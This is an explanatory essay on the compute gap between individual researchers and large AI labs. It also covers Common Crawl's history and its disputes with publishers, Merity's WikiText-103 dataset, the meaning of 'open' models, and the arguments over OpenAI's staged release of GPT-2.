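Better algorithms don't help a student much in competing with a laboratory that can use them too. If a new method halves the compute everybody needs, a student with one GPU and a laboratory with 100,000 can both do twice as much, but the laboratory still has 100,000 times as many GPUs. The compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold, so the share of the largest run that a fixed budget pays for shrinks by a factor of about 3.4 every year. This is close to Epoch's separate estimate that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year.

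The same figures give the time that someone has to wait before a frontier result comes within reach:

wait in years = ln(F / P) / ln(e × h)

F is the compute used for the frontier run, and P is the compute the person can afford today. The factors e and h are the yearly gains from algorithms and hardware. Grok 4, a model that xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. A gaming card does 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations in a month if it sustains 10¹⁴ a second, which is a generous assumption, so F is about two million times P. With e = 6 and h = 1.49, the wait is between six and seven years. With the same h, it is a little over five years if e = 10 and about ten if e = 2.7. These estimates are optimistic because they don't account for the card's small memory or leave any compute for trial runs.

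The wait also gets longer with each generation. Because F/P grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, someone who wants to match next year's largest model will have to wait about half a year longer than someone who wants to match this year's. A rule that predicts a fixed wait, whether one year or seven, can't hold while the largest budgets grow this fast.

The growth could slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, and argues that the leading companies can't keep outgrowing the world's supply of chips for many more years. Growth showed little sign of slowing by late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

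Merity hoped that researchers with little compute could catch up by trying more ideas, but large laboratories also use their hardware to try many ideas. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) says, based on media reports, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A company can also follow Merity's advice about fast baselines and run thousands of them at once.

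### Measuring the exclusion

None of this measures how many people have been discouraged, which was Merity's original complaint. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) comes closer. It found that purely academic teams had become a smaller part of research on compute-intensive topics, especially large general-purpose models, while the gap in computing resources between industry and universities widened. Academics had also moved towards using open models that companies had already trained. The timing fits Merity's account, but it doesn't prove that a lack of GPUs drove academics away, because companies also offer higher salaries and have products to build, and both would draw the same people to industry.

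Khandelwal and colleagues were more hopeful in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). They surveyed academics about their hardware and then measured how long it would take to train well-known models on it. They found that with better settings, four GPUs could train Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. Its makers had used 64 GPUs for three days, so the total fell from 192 GPU-days to 72. A university group can therefore train such a model, but it would struggle to do careful research on how to train one, since a ten-component ablation would occupy the same four GPUs for another six months.

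The price of renting hardware affects who is shut out more than who owns it does. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, by Epoch AI's count. But much of that is for rent, and a student who can afford to rent a GPU from Amazon still has access to one. Rental prices per GPU-hour rose by roughly 30% in the first months of 2026, an increase Epoch attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

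### The case against "bigger is better"

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) give the fullest later statement of a case like Merity's. They object to the field treating scale as the normal route to progress, though they don't deny that it can be useful. They also describe how the habit sustains itself. A few benchmarks define the state of the art, and increasing size is the easiest way to improve a score. Reviewers then ask for large experiments, and good scientific practice requires repeating each one many times. Most university laboratories can't afford this, so they turn to companies for access to compute.

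This mechanism explains exclusion better than Merity's account because it doesn't depend on researchers becoming discouraged. A student may test a good idea properly on one GPU and still have the paper rejected because the experiments were too small.

Much of their evidence comes from tasks where larger models help little. Decision-tree methods predict better than neural networks on the tables of data that businesses typically keep, and they run much faster. In one study, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, predicted the outcome of epilepsy surgery as well as deep learning did. A robot that learned household tasks relied on an 11-million-parameter vision network from 2016. These are better-documented examples of the neglected baselines Merity described. They show that large models are often the wrong tool, but they are weak evidence about general-purpose language models, which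 have kept improving with more training compute.

Varoquaux and colleagues also question the hope that efficiency will open up the field. When a resource becomes cheaper to use, people often use more of it in total, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. AlexNet was a large gain in efficiency, since a few GPUs did better than tens of thousands of ordinary processors, but researchers responded by training on far more GPUs. Merity expected cheaper methods to bring research back to the desktop, but the largest laboratories have mostly used the savings to build bigger models.

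### What remains out of reach

Most replies to these concerns are partly right. Academics can download a finished model and study how it works, where it fails and how to adapt it. They can rent hardware for a few days, as the GPT-2 reproduction shows. They can also choose problems that need little compute. Varoquaux and colleagues list many, such as estimating a model's uncertainty, separating cause from correlation and coping with data that differ from the training set. *AI and compute* emphasised growth, but it also said that many notable recent results had used modest amounts of compute.

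Governments can supply some of the rest. In an addendum to the same article, OpenAI's analysts recommended more public funding for academic AI research. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, with federal agencies and companies giving researchers computing time. Merity's objection to cloud credits applies here too. Researchers also have to submit a plan to get the time, which suits a well-defined project better than a year of trying odd ideas.

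The research these replies leave out is mostly on training itself, where small runs can't always substitute for large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances, conducted with a team at the University of Chicago, which found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

The Transformer's inventors trained their best model on eight GPUs in three and a half days, which a university group could have afforded. But nobody could have measured the architecture's full advantage over the LSTM without much larger runs. A student today might still invent the next such architecture on modest hardware, but would probably need help from somebody with a cluster to show that it should replace the current one.

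## Common Crawl, open data and open models

Before he trained language models, Merity helped Common Crawl supply text that other people would train theirs on. Common Crawl uses software to follow links across the web and save copies of the pages it reaches, then publishes them for anyone to download. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, the year he left Google. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), the Mozilla Foundation's study of Common Crawl, quotes an interview in which Elbaz called Google's "data moat" an incredible advantage and worried that Google would monopolise innovation. Elbaz was explaining why he had started another company, which sold location data, but Baack thinks the same motive applies to Common Crawl.

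By his own account, Merity crawled over 2.5 petabytes (2.5 million gigabytes) and 35 billion pages for Common Crawl. The July 2014 crawl, which he announced on Common Crawl's blog, held 3.6 billion pages in 266 terabytes, about a tenth of his total. Nagel (2016), an engineer who joined Common Crawl that year, said in his talk *Crawling the Web* that crawling is done centrally because a large crawl is expensive and difficult to run, and innovation rarely comes from new ways of collecting data.

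No crawler can save the whole web, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. In Merity's time, Common Crawl relied heavily on lists of addresses that other organisations donated, notably the search startup blekko. It later began to rank web domains by a measure called harmonic centrality:

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

The sum runs over all other domains y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from y to x. A domain that links directly to x adds 1 to its score, and a domain two links away adds 1/2. The crawler takes more pages from domains with high scores. This helps it avoid spam, but Baack points out that the crawler also tends to miss communities that few other sites link to. The archive is skewed towards English, and it never contains a complete copy of a site.

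### WikiText-103

Merity's own dataset, WikiText-103, was much smaller and tidier, with 103 million words of training text from Wikipedia. Its articles are long and mostly keep to one subject, so a model scores better if it can use text from much earlier in the article. To build the vocabulary, Merity split the text at spaces and punctuation and discarded every word that occurred fewer than three times, which left 267,735 distinct tokens.

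By 2019 Merity was calling himself the dataset's "foolish creator". Its large, closed vocabulary can't represent words outside it and wastes parameters. If a model uses 1,024 parameters to represent each token, as SHA-RNN does, this vocabulary needs about 274 million, five times as many as the whole SHA-RNN has. Most belong to rare words, so the model seldom uses them and easily overfits them. Merity converted the text to a vocabulary of 8,000 word fragments, which needs only about 8 million parameters.

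He also suspected that fragments gave a model an unfair advantage in comparisons. Suppose the next word is either "Dumbledore" or "Gandalf". A word-level model has to predict the whole name at once, whereas a fragment-level model is given the first piece of the answer before it predicts the rest. Merity compared this to cracking a password one letter at a time. The worry seems overstated, because a model's probability for a word is the product of its probabilities for the fragments. If it gives the first fragment a probability of 0.5 and the rest 1, the word still gets 0.5, the same as from a word-level model that splits its probability evenly between the two names.

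### Public works

Merity came closest to a general view of shared resources in his essay on Roman public works. He described how Rome supplied its citizens with water, subsidised grain and roads. The roads made soldiers' marching times predictable, and industry then took advantage of that predictability. He thought modern infrastructure changed purpose even more abruptly, and that people could build a "digital road" for free.

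He did not mention Common Crawl in the essay, but it is a good example of infrastructure whose purpose changed. Elbaz wanted to let others work with the web as Google did, and for most of Common Crawl's existence its users were mainly researchers in various fields. It fits the idea of a free road less well, because the Elbaz Family Foundation provides most of its money and Amazon hosts the archive under a sponsorship programme.

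Language models came to depend on the archive quite suddenly. Card notes in *Financing Common Crawl* that for GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected its own text from pages that Reddit users linked to. For GPT-3, in 2020, it turned to Common Crawl. Baack says the archive supplied more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens, which is right for the text OpenAI assembled. According to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the archive made up 60% of the training mix, because the company drew more often on smaller sources that it considered better.

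Baack then reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30, or 64%, had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. Most of those used a version that someone else had filtered, such as Google's C4. The number may be higher, since some developers disclosed too little to tell. BigScience, an international project to build an open model, added Common Crawl text partly because leaving it out might have invalidated comparisons with earlier models. Merity had complained that the field crowded around one architecture, and Common Crawl, an open dataset he had helped to build, was having a similar effect.

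### Who can use free data

Merity declared both the data moat and the compute moat dead in the title of his 2018 post. He was largely right about the data moat for general web text. Dozens of organisations have trained language models without running a search engine, and they could hardly have done so as quickly if each had needed to crawl the web itself.

But the archive can't replace all of a large company's data. To turn a language model into a useful assistant, developers also pay people to write example answers and rank the model's responses, and crawling the web doesn't supply that data. Some large sites, including Facebook and the New York Times, block the crawler from most or all of their pages.

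Free data is also worth more to people with more compute. Search Engine World's *What is the Common Crawl Database* describes the data as "paywalled by infrastructure". An early user, who had recently found that about 22% of 1.3 billion pages referred to Facebook, wrote on Common Crawl's blog that almost anyone could now study the web at scale. Counting references takes one pass through the text, but training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. That would take a gaming card about a century, even if the model fitted in its memory. The text is also hard to store, since the October 2026 crawl comes to 371 tebibytes uncompressed, enough to fill about a hundred four-terabyte drives.

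Open data narrowed the gap between Google and other organisations that could afford a cluster, but it probably widened the gap between those organisations and a student with one GPU, because a company with 10,000 GPUs gained far more from the same data. Students and small teams still benefited. Filtered collections such as C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb spare them most of the sorting, and more than 12,000 research papers have cited Common Crawl.

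### Consent and copyright

The archive consists of other people's writing, and most of those people never agreed to its use in AI. Merity anticipated part of this problem in *Texting Robots* (March 2022), which describes a program he wrote to interpret robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages of a website to leave alone. He warned that when an abusive crawler harms a site, the owner is about as likely to restrict crawling more generally as to block only that crawler. If enough owners imposed broader restrictions, he wrote, the benefits of crawling would go to "only a few massive companies".

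Something similar happened in August 2025, when Reddit found AI companies taking its posts from the Internet Archive's copies. Willison relayed the news that Reddit would block the Archive from nearly everything except its home page. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so any site can block it too.

Common Crawl's most serious dispute with publishers became public on 4 November 2025. In *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, an investigation for The Atlantic, Reisner (2025) accused Common Crawl of giving AI companies a back door to paywalled journalism and said it appeared to be lying to publishers about it. Many news sites send the full article to every visitor and rely on a script in the browser to hide it from people who haven't subscribed, so a crawler that saves the page without running the script keeps the whole text.

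Common Crawl's director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denied lying and denied that the crawler goes behind paywalls. Both descriptions of the paywalls could be accurate, since a crawler doesn't always need to log in or break into anything to collect text that a publisher meant to sell.

The accounts of deletion are harder to reconcile. The Atlantic reported that articles from the New York Times and Danish publishers were still in the archive after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them. Skrenta answered that Common Crawl starts removals promptly but has never claimed that they are instantaneous or complete. Removal is slow because the archive's files are append-only and can't be altered once they are written, but it is still unclear what Common Crawl led publishers to believe.

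The Atlantic also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each given Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023. The donations make Common Crawl a less neutral party when publishers and AI companies disagree, though they don't prove that the donors influenced what it collects.

In 2026, lawyers for a group of US publishers demanded that Common Crawl stop scraping their sites and delete its archive of their work, according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. The dispute depends largely on fair use, the part of US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. Law360's *AI Models' Link to Nonprofit Data Raises Fair Use Question* describes AI companies' argument that their use is fair because nonprofits collect the material for academic research and give it away. This argument seems weak by itself, because a nonprofit's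 reason for collecting an article differs from a company's reason for training a commercial product on it.

Common Crawl is still active, and its October 2026 release contains 2.16 billion pages. The organisation now publishes a list of every legal request to opt out and advises site owners on how to stay visible to AI systems. Its website cites a 2025 conference paper which found that respecting robots.txt opt-outs barely reduces a model's general knowledge. If that holds, developers of general models have little to lose by respecting publishers' wishes.

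### What an outsider can reproduce

A developer can publish a model's training data, code, finished weights or any combination of them, and companies call most of these releases "open". Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, publishes all three for its OLMo models, along with copies saved at various points in training. People usually call such models fully open.

| What is public | Example | What an outsider can do |
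|---|---|---|
| Data | Common Crawl | Study the text or train a different model on it |
| Code and data | SHA-RNN, trained on enwik8 | Train the model again and change one part |
| Weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Run the finished model, test it and adapt it |
| Weights, code and data | OLMo | All of these, and trace the model's behaviour back to its training |

Open weights let an outsider check a model's reported scores, but checking that a particular method produced them requires the data, the code, the training settings and enough compute. Karpathy, for example, could cheaply match GPT-2's score, but he could not repeat the original training run because OpenAI never published the training text. Merity's ablations require code and data much more than weights, and his SHA-RNN release met that standard.

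Most of the strongest open models offer only weights, and they are now close to the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis to estimate that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, so the lag in at least one skill is longer than Raschka's average. Neither estimate counts models that companies keep to themselves.

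These models are too large for a student to run, despite the short lag. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, which would fill the memory of about 44 top gaming cards.

### GPT-2 and the case against release

Some people think companies shouldn't publish the weights of powerful models at all. That argument reached a wide audience in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November.

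Lowe (2019), a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, took the worry seriously in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. He noted that governments already hired thousands of people to write slanted comments, and that a good text generator would let people without such budgets do the same. He also conceded that GPT-2 contained no new algorithm and was "just scaling up" earlier work, the kind of research Merity distrusted. But Lowe thought that finding out how strong a scaled-up model could be was an important contribution, and what followed seems to support him.

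Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. EFF, the digital-rights group, pointed out that OpenAI had given a few journalists the full model before it published the research. The researcher Matt Gardner, quoted in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, knew of no researchers who had been allowed to see the model. Lowe admitted that outsiders couldn't know OpenAI's motives, but argued that the field needed rules for such cases regardless.

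TWIML held its panel in the same month, with two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, and three outsiders: Merity, Robert Munro, and Anima Anandkumar of NVIDIA and Caltech. According to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, Askell and Brundage said that OpenAI wasn't confident the good uses would outnumber the bad. Anandkumar answered that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and would do little to stop malicious people from copying it. Her first point is close to Merity's complaint about exclusion. However, VentureBeat did not quote Merity, and his presence on the panel doesn't show that he agreed with her.

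Anandkumar was right about copying. CSET reports that several researchers replicated all or part of GPT-2 in 2019, years before Karpathy's $73 run. Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) quotes a later essay by Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019. Clark compared forecasting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

GPT-2 was a poor test of the safety objection, though, because it was fairly harmless and cheap to reproduce. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user or withdraw the model, but once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. How much danger a release adds depends on how soon the same people could have obtained an equally capable model anyway, which for GPT-2 was a matter of months. One person with a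 gaming card would have to wait years before they could train a model equal to today's largest, so publishing the weights of those models makes a much bigger difference.

OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in responsible disclosure, a computer security practice in which whoever finds a software flaw tells the maker before the public. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) questions that analogy. A software company can usually fix a flaw soon after learning of it, but no patch can make people immune to persuasive fake text. The analogy works better for hacking. If open-weight models trail the best closed models by six or seven months in cybersecurity, defenders have about that long to use the closed models to find and fix software flaws before anyone can download a model of similar skill.

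The usual reply is that outsiders can't find a model's faults without access to it. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) draws on a long-standing lesson of computer security, that hiding how a system works is a poor way to protect it. OpenAI's own research partnerships support the need for access. MIT Technology Review reported that in one of them, Cornell researchers found that readers believed GPT-2's articles nearly as often as real New York Times articles.

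But the Cornell researchers needed only OpenAI's permission, not a public release. Giving vetted researchers access is therefore a reasonable policy for the most dangerous models, at least for safety research. It helps the amateurs and independent researchers Merity was worried about much less, because a company is more likely to choose a university team than someone working alone.
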